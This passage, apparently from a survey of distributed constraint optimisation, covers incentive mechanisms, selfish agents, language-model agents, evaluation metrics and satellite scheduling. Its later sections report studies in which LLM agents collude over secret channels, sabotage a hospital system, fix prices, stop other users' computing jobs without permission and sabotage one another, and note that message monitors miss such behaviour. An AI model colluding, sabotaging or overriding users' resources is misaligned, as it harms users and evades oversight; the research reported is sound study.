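With this mechanism, an agent that knows of a useful lie can do at least as well by submitting it as an appeal, so it has no good reason to misreport. This doesn't prove that honesty is always best, but it might be enough for a household's software, which is unlikely to search for clever lies in secret. The appeals require extra runs of the solver, but local search is usually fast enough to allow them.

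### Accepting a small gain from lying

A third response is to tolerate lies that gain the liar very little. Under VCG payments, an agent's net benefit rises and falls with the total. If the solver is always within $b$ of the optimum, an honest agent already gets within $b$ of its best possible result, so no lie can gain it more than $b$. In the MGM example, the solver missed the optimum by 1, and A gained exactly 1 by lying.

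Adopt can guarantee such a $b$, but $b$ is an error in the total cost across all agents, and a single agent's stake is much smaller. Suppose a thousand households have a total cost of 200, and using the later hour causes each a discomfort of at most 1. An error of 1% in the total is 2, more than any household could save by avoiding the later hour.

The payments are even more sensitive to errors, since each is a small difference between two large totals. Nisan gives an example from a US government auction to buy back radio spectrum from television stations. The optimisation software provably achieved 97% of the best possible value, but some of the VCG payments calculated from its answers were negative.

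The prospects are better for continuous problems, where variables can take any value in a range. If the costs are also convex, which rules out misleading local minima, an algorithm can get as close to the exact optimum as the agents want by running for more rounds. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) uses this to define asymptotic incentive compatibility, which a procedure has if enough rounds can make the gain from cheating as small as anyone likes. More rounds of MGM wouldn't have this effect, because MGM can't leave a local minimum once it gets stuck there.

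Tanaka and colleagues also show why agents shouldn't simply pay a market price. Two agents share one unit of a resource, and an agent that receives $z$ has a cost of $(z-1)^2$. The algorithm adjusts a price until the agents' demands add up to 1. If both are honest, each gets half at a price of 1, and its total cost, including the payment, is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. If agent 1 always asks for a third instead, the price settles at 2/3 and its total cost falls to 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. Agent 1 gains by asking for less because this lowers the price of everything it buys.

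The same trick fails with VCG payments because Agent 1's cost then changes in step with the two agents' combined cost before payments, which rises from 1/2 to 5/9 when Agent 1 asks for a third. Market prices are safer when there are thousands of agents and none can noticeably affect the price. The pricing methods in the section on splitting problems gave agents no reason to be honest, because nobody paid the prices.

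### Recent mechanisms for continuous problems

*A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) assumes that agents are selfish and would also like to harm the others. The agents run one optimisation that includes everyone, and another for each agent that leaves that agent out. They can use any standard algorithm based on gradients, which measure how fast costs change. They send their final answers to a central unit, which takes the median so that one false answer has little effect. The agents then report what these outcomes would cost them, and the unit sets the payments, using the gradients to check the reports.

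Agents never have to reveal their full cost functions, but the central unit does much more than M-DPOP's bank. The honesty guarantee is asymptotic and applies only to strongly convex costs, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single lowest point.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency*, allow both costs and limits to depend on several agents at once. In one of their examples, suppliers slow each other down on shared roads but must jointly meet customers' orders. They designed a faster distributed algorithm for such problems and combined it with two kinds of incentive, a price per unit and VCG payments. In their experiments, neither incentive was consistently better for the participants. The example of the two agents sharing a resource is a reason to be careful with the price per unit when there are only a few suppliers.

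Neither mechanism applies directly to the five households, because a household can't split a washing cycle between 18:00 and 20:00 the way a supplier can split its goods between roads. The households could solve a continuous version and round the answer to whole plans, but the result would again be approximate, and the argument for honesty would no longer hold.

### Selfish agents in systems without payments

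Many systems don't use payments. In I-EPOS, each agent decides how much weight to give its own discomfort, and nothing stops it from ignoring the shared cost. Whether this matters depends on how many agents ignore that cost.

Suppose all five households would prefer the earlier hour. The selfish ones insist on it, while the others choose whatever is best for the grid:

| Selfish households | Best loads the others can reach | Grid cost |
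|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6 | 0 |
| A, B | 6, 6 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 8, 4 | 8 |
| A, B, C, D | 10, 2 | 32 |
| All five | 12, 0 | 72 |

The first two selfish households do not harm the grid, because the cooperative households can compensate for them. Once the selfish households have more load than the earlier hour should carry, each additional one raises the cost by more than the last. Meanwhile, the cooperative households bear the discomfort, which gives them a reason to become selfish too.

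*Optimization under Attack* (Aldawsari and Pournaras, 2025) measured this effect in I-EPOS with 1,000 electricity users, 266 voters choosing a compromise between candidates, and 72 people deciding how much personal data to share. It varied the number of selfish agents, the weight they gave to their own discomfort, and their positions in the tree.

The electricity and voting results follow the same pattern as the table. The shared cost for electricity stayed low while fewer than 30% of agents were selfish and their weight on discomfort was below 0.8. With weights of 0.9 or more, it rose noticeably when more than 30% of agents were selfish, and very steeply above 85%. Voting tolerated selfishness in about half of the voters. Data sharing was much more fragile. Its cost stayed low only when fewer than 20% of agents were selfish and their weights were below 0.2. This may be because there were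 few participants, with only three plans each, so the unselfish agents had less room to compensate.

An agent with a weight of 0.8 may not be very selfish, because inefficiency values are often much larger than discomfort values. The threshold might be quite different if both were on the same scale.

Aldawsari and Pournaras divide damage into three levels, which they call resilience, vulnerability and collapse. They set the boundaries with a statistical method that sorts the measured costs into three groups, so "collapse" means a high cost compared with the other runs, not necessarily a power cut. If every agent cares only about its own discomfort, each chooses its favourite plan, as it would without coordination.

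The position of a completely selfish agent matters a great deal. A single one at the root of the electricity tree raised the inefficiency to 272, compared with 0.8 for one at the bottom, probably because the root makes the final decision on every proposed change. With weights of 0.7 or less, the inefficiency stayed below about 0.5 wherever the selfish agents were. An operator could therefore prevent much of the damage by running the root on a device it controls.

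These agents were selfish but otherwise followed the procedure. They didn't send false sums, which could do more harm because every agent above relies on them. An operator can check for sums that no combination of plans could produce, but false preferences are harder to detect. Zhong and Angeli note that an agent that replaces its true cost function with another and then follows the algorithm correctly looks just like an honest agent with unusual preferences.

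## Using language models as the agents

The algorithms in earlier sections start from cost tables, but people rarely describe their preferences in numbers. A resident might write that they'd rather not run the washing machine late but will if it really helps. Language models can interpret such a message, so researchers have begun building them into DCOP agents. In some designs the model only works out the costs, and in others it runs the whole negotiation.

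### Turning words into costs

Older methods fill gaps in a cost table by asking people questions. Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, note that these questions often follow fixed templates and require a numerical answer, which may not be a natural way to express a preference. In their extension of the DCOP, people give instructions in words or pictures, and the agents infer the variables, values and costs.

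An agent can infer the wrong costs. If household A's software overestimates how much the resident dislikes the later hour, the result can be the same as if A had deliberately exaggerated its discomfort.

Such mistakes are easy to miss because the software still runs. Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026) point out in *OptiLoop* that an agent generated from a text description can pass its own checks and still misrepresent costs or respond incorrectly to incentives. They therefore test each generated agent in short coordination runs with a fixed partner and repair it based on how it behaves.

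An assistant with access to its user's calendar and inbox also has to decide how much to tell other assistants. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models make this decision when they schedule meetings.

### From choosing values to running the algorithm

Mahmud and colleagues compare three designs:

- **Instruction-following agents** run a version of DSA in which a language model chooses the values. The model first writes to each neighbour to describe what its user wants. In every round, it reads the neighbours' descriptions and current values and names the value it considers best. Ordinary code adopts that value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
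- **Conversational agents** use the model to agree on costs. Suppose two neighbours should avoid the same colour, but one user likes red best and the other likes blue best. They may disagree about whether a clash on red is worse than a clash on blue. Their models exchange draft cost tables and revise them, for two rounds in the tests. The agents can settle any remaining difference by averaging, and then run ordinary DSA on the agreed tables.
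- **Algorithm-simulating agents** have no fixed procedure. The model reads a log of events so far and decides every step itself, including when to send a message.

The researchers tested these designs on problems with 10 agents, 23 links and four values per variable. In one task, agents chose colours according to written instructions. The average costs over the second half of each run were:

| Model | Instruction-following | Conversational | Algorithm-simulating |
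|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 117.8 | 160.2 | 159.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.3 | 103.3 | 159.9 |
| GPT-4o | 100.5 | 97.4 | 103.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1 | 111.5 | 89.5 |

Ordinary DSA, using handwritten cost tables, had an average cost of 74.9, compared with 161.1 for random choices. The best language model result, from GPT-4o-mini, was 18% higher than DSA's. Llama did no better than chance when it had to simulate the algorithm. GPT-4o-mini simulated the first ten rounds perfectly, but later made only about 65% of its decisions correctly.

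Three of the four models did worse when they had to agree on cost tables than when they chose values directly, so writing a good table seems to be harder. But an agreed table lets the agents calculate the global cost and keep the best joint choice they find. Keeping the best choice lowered GPT-4o's average from 97.4 to 74.2 and Llama's from 103.3 to 82.7. DSA still did better, with its best choices averaging 55.6.

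In meeting scheduling, the instruction-following version of GPT-4o-mini had an average cost of 40.1, lower than DSA's 48.1. DSA can get stuck at poor solutions, so this doesn't show that the model was close to the optimum.

On larger colouring problems with 50 agents, GPT-4o-mini's solution cost was 21% above DSA's. ModernBERT, a much smaller model, matched DSA almost exactly after training on 8,000 of DSA's decisions. However, it works well only with prompts similar to its training data, so it loses much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

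### Letting the models find their own strategy

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, gave language models a task and a list of neighbours, but no algorithm. The agents exchanged text messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds and then each gave an answer. There were five tasks:

- **Colouring:** every agent picks a colour that none of its neighbours has.
- **Matching:** agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
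- **Vertex cover:** the agents select coordinators so that every link has one at either end, and none is unnecessary.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent becomes the leader.
- **Consensus:** all agents choose the same number, 0 or 1.

These are tasks that a group either solves or fails, without costs to minimise. The colouring task is easy for ordinary code. There is always one more colour than any agent has neighbours, so agents that choose one after another can always find a free colour. The models still failed often, on networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents:

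| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 75% | 73% | 89% | 99% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 55% | 40% | 96% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 55% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 27% | 92% | 92% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 20% | 7% | 56% | 85% | 38% |

Of the other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking solved 68% of the problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash 48%, GPT-4.1 mini 45%, Llama 4 Scout 34% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 26%.

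In further tests on larger networks, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell to nearly zero with 100 agents. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts the whole network as failed if one agent gives a wrong answer. If each agent independently got its part right 97% of the time, a network of 16 would succeed 61% of the time and a network of 100 only 5% of the time.

The transcripts show other causes. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours about it. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, even when it was wrong.

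### Giving the models part of an algorithm

If the difficulty is finding a shared strategy, supplying one should help. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested this on three of the AgentsNet tasks. Each had a local version, which neighbours can settle among themselves, and a global version, which depends on the whole network:

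| Task | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring | One more colour than the largest number of neighbours | Only three colours |
| Matching | No two neighbours are both unpaired | As many pairs as possible |
| Vertex cover | No coordinator is unnecessary | As few coordinators as possible |

The main algorithm was a simple heuristic in which an agent commits to a choice once its higher-priority neighbours have done so. Some agents received no part of the algorithm. Others received its helper functions, either described in words or written in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The rest received pseudocode for the main procedure alone or for the whole algorithm.

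The table shows the average errors of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 15 networks of 16 agents. The error is the natural logarithm of one plus the squared number of mistakes, so one mistake scores 0.69, two score 1.61 and three score 2.30. In the global versions, the number of mistakes is mainly the distance from the optimum.

| Task | No guidance | Functions in words | Functions in pseudocode | Main procedure | Whole algorithm |
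|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local colouring | 1.99 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Local matching | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.85 | 2.61 |
| Local vertex cover | 2.74 | 2.21 | 3.03 | 2.34 | 3.48 |
| Global colouring | 2.35 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 2.49 | 1.89 |
| Global matching | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.37 | 1.85 |
| Global vertex cover | 2.90 | 2.35 | 3.29 | 2.83 | 3.68 |

These figures support a weaker claim than Rachmut and colleagues' conclusion that partial pseudocode consistently beats no guidance. Pseudocode for the helper functions improved colouring and matching but made both versions of vertex cover worse. Only the description in words helped in all six tasks. Outside local colouring, most of the improvements are also small compared with the standard errors, which range from about 0.1 to 0.5. Providing the whole algorithm often made results worse, and more than doubled the error in local matching.

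The effect also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B generally improved with any form of guidance, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. Both did worse than Gemini.

Ordinary Python code running the same heuristic had an error of 0 on the local tasks, compared with 0.34, 0.78 and 2.21 for the best Gemini agents. The code also did best on the global tasks, though not perfectly, because the heuristic doesn't guarantee an optimum.

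The researchers repeated the global tasks with a backtracking search, which finds an optimal solution if it can finish. Some Gemini agents beat the search because the researchers limited it to the same small number of communication rounds. The guidance was also less reliable. Giving Gemini the whole algorithm cut the vertex cover error from 2.90 to 1.54, but eight of the twelve combinations of task and guidance did worse than no guidance.

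Language models can do much better when given clear numerical information. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), agents based on GPT-4.1 received structured prompts with explicit quantities and divided up destinations on a grid. They completed the whole task almost as quickly as they would have under an optimal solver's plan. But if a problem is already in numbers and a suitable algorithm exists, running that algorithm is the safer choice.

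### Measuring the harm from collusion

Agents that can write anything to each other can also make private arrangements. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses DCOPs to measure the harm these arrangements do. In a DCOP, the designer has a formula for the total reward of every joint choice, so an auditor can calculate what the reward would have been if some agents had chosen differently, without running the conversation again. All the choices also take effect at the same time, so the auditor doesn't have to account for delayed effects.

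Let $F_n$ be the total reward that the designer intended and $x^\star$ the joint choice that maximises it. A group $S$ of two or more agents is $\Delta$-collusive, for some $\Delta > 0$, if

$$F_n(x^\star) - F_n(\tilde{x}_S \oplus \bar{x}_{-S}) \geq \Delta$$

Here $\tilde{x}_S$ are the group's choices, $\bar{x}_{-S}$ are the choices the other agents would make without collusion, and $\oplus$ combines the two. The left side is the regret. When the optimum is too hard to find, the auditor can replace $x^\star$ with the result the same agents reach under normal conditions.

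The optimum puts households A and B in the later hour, at a total cost of 1. Suppose A and C instead agree to stay in the earlier hour. If everyone else keeps to the optimal plan, the loads are 9 and 3 and the cost is 18, so the regret is 17. If E notices and moves to the later hour, the cost falls to 2 and the regret to 1. The measured harm depends heavily on what the auditor assumes the other households will do.

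Honest mistakes also cause regret, so the researchers combined this measure with two others. The first, coalition advantage, is based on how much more reward each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. It is the average of this amount among agents outside the coalition minus the average among those inside it. For the second, GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

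The study used meeting scheduling, the allocation of software tasks and patient transfers between hospitals. In the main experiment, two agents received a secret channel, and the researchers compared the results with runs that had only a public one. They tested 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Instructions to the two agents | Coalition advantage rose | Message rating rose by at least 1 |
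|---|---|---|
| Work for the common goal | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |
| Maximise the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to. The count in the first row is weak evidence for this. If the secret channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 would rise about a third of the time. The channel also gives the pair more room to coordinate, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the benefit of extra communication. In one example that they class as unprompted collusion, an agent only claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work.

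A more useful result is that agents' messages and actions often disagree. Some agents planned to collude but then made ordinary choices, while others gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. Across models, the message and action measures had a weak negative correlation. An operator who monitors only the messages could therefore miss harmful behaviour and raise false alarms.

In the hospital task, colluding groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources were much better at achieving hidden goals than groups of ordinary departments. When such a group tried to sabotage the system, regret reached 0.16 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Presenting bad choices to other agents as helpful was the most reliable form of persuasion. Claiming authority sometimes backfired, because the colluders ended up competing for the same task.

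Auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion. But the audits depend on the auditor already knowing which agents might be working together, and most of the experiments used copies of a single model.

Agents may not need a private channel to coordinate prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight Claude agents acted as competing sellers. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices through a public listings board. Incentive payments wouldn't necessarily stop this behaviour, because groups can also manipulate VCG payments.

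### One agent each, or one for everyone

Agents can also produce poor results without colluding. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, which is a single agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. They tested four environments. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, when the team's agents could send messages:

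| Environment | What the users share | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs | A budget too small for all the jobs | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | One or two testing machines before a deadline | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | A fully booked appointment calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
| Personal assistants | A group food order or booking | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

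The percentages in the first two rows are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the proportion of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The last row gives the proportion of runs in which the final order or booking met one user's special request.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and Qwen3.8-max in some of the environments. Teams generally did worse than the coordinator with these models too. The largest gap in the clinic was for GPT-5.6-sol. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, its coordinator succeeded in 92.6% of cases and its team in 56.9%.

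The agents failed in different ways, so no single remedy worked everywhere:

- **Computing jobs.** Many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team leader improved the results at every size. With a leader told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight even beat the coordinator. But the coordinator's instructions were only to do its best for everyone, so this comparison partly measures the instructions.
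- **Software release.** Teams rarely put the most valuable changes first. When a leader and all the agents knew the priority order, and the leader dropped the least important change at the start, both models reached 97%.
- **Clinic.** Agents often offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Telling them to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5.
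- **Personal assistants.** Agents often placed the order before they had read all their messages. The researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read them. This rescued 73.1% of the cases for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when they simply ran the cases again. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference.

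Direct messages between agents didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without them and 69.5% with them, and could read shared patient notes either way. In the computing environment, removing messages cut the Opus 5 teams' score from 30% to 7%.

Good group results can also hide bad behaviour. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, though the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk might not consider those runs successful.

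Conflicts can escalate when the users' goals are incompatible. Anthropic told each of three copies of a Claude model to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies began sabotaging one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the conflict never settled. If the three demands had been hard constraints in a DCOP, a complete algorithm would have detected that no joint choice could satisfy them all.

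The tasks in *Worse Together* aren't formal DCOPs. They unfold over time, and the agents have to infer from what users write how much each request matters. The computing and release tasks have a calculable optimum, but the agents never see the values used to calculate it. The personal assistant score counts only whether one request was met, so a team could satisfy everyone else and still fail.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from misunderstanding the users and how much from poor coordination. The coordinator also has the advantage of receiving all the users' requests directly, which a DCOP normally rules out. The study gives good evidence that separate agents can waste shared resources, but it doesn't test whether a standard DCOP algorithm, given the same preferences as cost tables, would close the gap.

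## Testing whether the result is good enough

A global cost on its own doesn't show whether a joint choice is good. If 1,000 households end up with a cost of 210, the optimum could be 209 or 20. An operator needs something to compare the result with, and should also check what resources the agents used to reach it.

### What to compare the cost with

The best comparison is the exact optimum, but finding it usually requires shrinking the problem until a complete algorithm can finish. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* does this for satellites whose observation requests change during the day. A centralised branch-and-bound solver, given all the changes in advance, found optimal schedules for up to 500 requests with 200 satellites and up to 1,000 requests with 108 satellites. A real scheduler doesn't have the changes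 in advance, so part of its gap to this optimum is unavoidable.

On ten problems with 200 satellites, the average gaps were:

| Method | Gap to the optimum | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| D-NSS (neighbourhood search that repairs the old schedule) | 1.9% | 7.3 kB |
| Random scheduling | 2.5% | none |
| Neighbourhood search from scratch | 2.6% | 13.2 kB |
| DSA from scratch | 3.8% | 718 kB |
| DSA that repairs the old schedule | 4.2% | 981 kB |
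| Greedy scheduling | 8.4% | none |

Satellites that filled their schedules at random, without exchanging messages, did better than both versions of DSA. With 200 satellites for at most 500 requests, there was probably enough spare capacity that coordination hardly mattered. With 108 satellites, random scheduling fell 14.9% short of the optimum, while D-NSS fell only 0.1% short. Small instances can be too easy to test coordination, and comparing against a random baseline is a quick way to check for this.

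When an exact answer isn't available, the next best reference is a lower bound from a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some rule loosened. The relaxed problem still allows every joint choice that the original allows, so its minimum cost can't be higher than the original's.

A centralised solver that has all the data is a weaker reference, because it may miss the optimum too. For large problems, the satellite researchers used squeaky wheel optimisation, a heuristic that rebuilds the schedule repeatedly and gives priority to whatever it failed to fit in last time. If a distributed method matches the quality of that solver's schedule, distributing the problem has not made the result worse than the solver's, but both schedules could still be poor.

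Beating a simple method such as DSA is the weakest evidence, since it shows only that the extra effort improved the result. Greedy scheduling is also worth including because it resembles the planners that already run on some spacecraft, so the comparison shows what an operator might gain by switching.

### Turning a bound into a maximum gap

Suppose the agents' joint choice costs $C$, and a relaxation shows that no joint choice costs less than $L$. The agents' choice is then at most $C - L$ above the optimum. If $L$ is positive, the relative gap is at most $(C - L)/L$. For the 1,000 households, if the bound were 200 and their joint choice cost 210, that choice would be at most 10, or 5%, above the optimum.

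To get a bound for the five households, imagine that they can divide their loads between the two hours, with discomfort in proportion. B and E don't mind the later hour, so they use it, which gives loads of 7 and 5. Among the others, A has the lowest discomfort per unit, at 1/3. If A moves $x$ units to the later hour, the total cost is

$$2(1-x)^2 + \frac{x}{3}$$

This is lowest at $x = 11/12$, where it equals $23/72$, or about 0.32.

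Suppose a local search has stopped with A, C and D in the earlier hour, at a cost of 2. The bound shows that this is at most 1.68 above the optimum. Real households can't divide their loads, so every joint choice has a whole-number cost. The optimum is therefore at least 1, and the maximum gap falls to 1, which is also the true gap.

The percentage gap between a result and the optimum depends on the zero point of the cost scale. Ignoring discomfort, loads of 7 and 5 have a squared-deviation cost of 2, and the optimum is 0, so the gap is infinite. The pairwise tables describe the same problem with 42 added to every cost, so the costs become 44 and 42 and the gap is 4.8%. Adding a large enough constant could make any poor result look nearly optimal.

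A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the average cost of a random choice and the bound the agents have closed. Random joint choices have an average squared-deviation cost of 15 and the bound is 0, so a solution with a cost of 2 closes 13/15 of the gap, or 87%. The pairwise tables give the same percentage because the constant cancels.

Some upper bounds are too loose to show how close a result is to the optimum. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses an upper bound on observations that assumes a satellite can observe every visible target at once. A centralised method reached about 50% of this bound and a decentralised one about 25%. The optimum must be at least as good as the centralised result, so the decentralised method achieved between about a quarter and a half of the optimum. The researchers attributed most of the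 difference between the two methods to the heavy clustering of targets in this test and to the decentralised method's rule that each target has a single owner. That rule wasted opportunities for neighbouring teams to observe the target, and more rounds of bidding wouldn't recover them.

Some algorithms, including Adopt and Bounded Max-Sum, return an answer with a bound on how far it can be from optimal. The general guarantees for $k$-optimal solutions are usually too weak to help much.

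### What to measure besides the final cost

If the agents may have to stop early, the operator should check the best joint choice found so far after each second or round, because an algorithm that gives the best result after an hour may do much worse than others after ten seconds.

It also matters whether the agents carry out what they agreed. In the satellite problem with changing requests, a request counts only when a satellite has taken the picture. A satellite might schedule a picture for noon, then drop it at 11:00 to make room for something else. The morning's schedule would have looked complete, but the request may never be fulfilled.

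Communication should be measured by both the number of messages and their total size, since methods such as DPOP send few but large messages. One simple measure of privacy loss is the share of an agent's cost table that other agents could work out from the messages they receive.

Computation is harder to compare fairly because running times, such as those Zilberstein and colleagues report for colouring problems, depend on the computer and the quality of the code. Many DCOP researchers instead count non-concurrent constraint checks, where a check means looking up one cost. The broader term "non-concurrent logic operations" also covers other basic steps.

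To count non-concurrent constraint checks, each agent keeps a counter and attaches its value to every message. An agent that receives a higher value raises its own counter to match, then adds any further checks it does. Suppose A does 100 checks while C does 60, and both send their results to D, which does 40 more. The agents have done 200 checks in total, but D's counter reads 140 because A and C worked at the same time.

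The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. One step of MGM-2 needs five exchanges of messages, while one step of DSA needs one, so counting steps flatters MGM-2. Here is an invented comparison between a method with five exchanges per step and one with a single exchange:

| | Five exchanges per step | One exchange per step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 60 |
| Exchanges | 100 | 60 |
| Computation (operations) | 50,000 | 80,000 |
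| Time if messages arrive instantly | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Time if each exchange takes 2,000 operations | 250,000 | 200,000 |

The first method is faster only if an exchange takes less than 750 operations. The ranking also reverses in the satellite scheduling results, where iterative pricing fulfilled the most requests but sent the most messages.

### When messages arrive late

Most simulations deliver every message before the next round begins. In a real network, messages can arrive late or out of order, and the problems this causes depend on whether the agents wait for each message.

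If they don't wait, they may act on old information. Suppose all five households start in the earlier hour, then A and B move to the later one, and the loads balance at 6 and 6. C has heard about A's move but not B's, so it believes the loads are 9 and 3 and moves too. C expects to reduce the cost from 18 to 2, but raises it from 0 to 8. MGM's guarantee that the cost never rises depends on up-to-date messages.

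If the agents do wait, the slowest message determines how long each exchange takes. When delays are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 operations, an agent with 34 neighbours waits about 9,700 operations for the last message. Each step of MGM-2 has five exchanges, so the waiting adds up to nearly 49,000 operations per step, not counting computation.

A communication-aware DCOP includes these delays in the model. It adds a communication graph in which each edge has a probability distribution for the delay between two agents. Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh (2024), in *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, designed a pair-move algorithm for this model, called LAMDLS-2. It avoids the negotiations that MGM-2 uses to form pairs:

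1. Each agent draws a random number and sends it to its neighbours. An agent whose number is lower than all its neighbours' takes colour 1. The others wait for their lower-numbered neighbours to choose, then take the lowest colour that no neighbour has.
2. An agent waits until its neighbours with lower colours have finished their turn. It then offers to pair with a neighbour whose colour is one higher than its own, and sends that neighbour its cost tables and its neighbours' current values.
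3. The neighbour picks the best values for both of them. An agent without a partner picks its own best value.
4. The agents draw new numbers and start again, so every pair of neighbours eventually gets a chance to move together.

Neighbours outside a pair never change their values at the same time as the pair, so the global cost can't rise. The agents eventually reach a 2-optimal choice, as they do with MGM-2.

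The experiments compared LAMDLS-2 with MGM-2 on random graphs, scale-free networks and colouring problems, with 50 agents and 100 problems of each kind. Messages arrived without delay, with random delays of up to 5,000 or 10,000 operations, or with delays that grew with the number of messages in transit. Without delays, LAMDLS-2 converged faster on everything except colouring, where the two were about equal. In most tests, delays slowed MGM-2 much more than LAMDLS-2. On dense graphs, where 70% of pairs of agents were neighbours, LAMDLS-2 with the longest random delays converged sooner than MGM-2 with no delays. LAMDLS-2 also sent fewer messages, and its agents spent less time idle.

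The final costs were similar. The only statistically significant difference was on colouring problems, where LAMDLS-2 did better ($p = 0.005$). On the other problems the $p$-values were between 0.48 and 0.84.

This is good evidence that LAMDLS-2 handles delays better than MGM-2, but the experiments didn't include lost messages or DSA, which needs fewer exchanges per step. They also didn't measure privacy. Every offer includes the sender's cost tables, and because the pairs keep changing, an agent may eventually reveal its tables to all its neighbours.

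LAMDLS-2 is less attractive when all households are neighbours of one another. Each household then needs its own colour, and only one pair can work at a time. With 1,000 households, a single pass requires a chain of about 2,500 messages, each waiting for the one before. In the five-household example with loads of 7 and 5, A and E are the only pair that can fix the imbalance, and a random order pairs them one time in five.

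### How far to trust published comparisons

Most experiments on these algorithms use artificial problems with tens or hundreds of agents. Random graphs make it easy to vary one feature at a time, but they lack the structure, such as eight households on each transformer, that often determines whether a real problem is easy to solve.

Tuning can also account for part of a reported lead. If ten settings are equally good and the results vary by chance, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of problems and reporting results on another, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for colouring. In their satellite experiments, the best step size ranged from 0.01 for one algorithm to 50 for another, so a setting that suits one algorithm may be useless for another.

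The effect of one component also depends on the others. Keeping separate regrets for different combinations of neighbours' choices improved every regret-matching algorithm that the team combined with iterative pricing, but made them all worse when combined with constraint generation. The ranking of algorithms under one method wouldn't have predicted their ranking under the other.

Simulated agents are also usually identical and always follow the algorithm. All 60 satellites in that study had the same memory and camera limits, and none belonged to a company with other customers to serve.

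### What has been deployed

Satellite operators still mostly schedule from the ground with centralised software. The main planned test of distributed scheduling in orbit is NASA's FAME (Federated Autonomous MEasurement) project. NASA's *FAME* page describes a system that would connect dozens of spacecraft from different companies and space agencies and divide observation requests among them without a central mission controller.

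The project formally started in summer 2025. NASA JPL, the laboratory that leads it, planned to have its software on 7 spacecraft by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027, with a stretch goal of 60 by summer 2028. The partners' announcements fit a gradual start:

- Byrne (2026), in *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL*, announced in April that two Open Cosmos satellites would take part in a network of more than 50.
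- A statement from the satellite company Loft Orbital on Business Wire said that its flight demonstrations would begin in June 2026, with more satellites to follow in 2027 and 2028.

One of FAME's techniques, dynamic targeting, lets a satellite analyse what lies ahead and redirect its own sensor within 30 to 60 seconds, for example to avoid clouds, but it involves only one agent. An earlier set of NASA JPL slides listed multi-agent scheduling among the next steps after dynamic targeting. There don't seem to be any published results yet from satellites dividing up requests among themselves in orbit.

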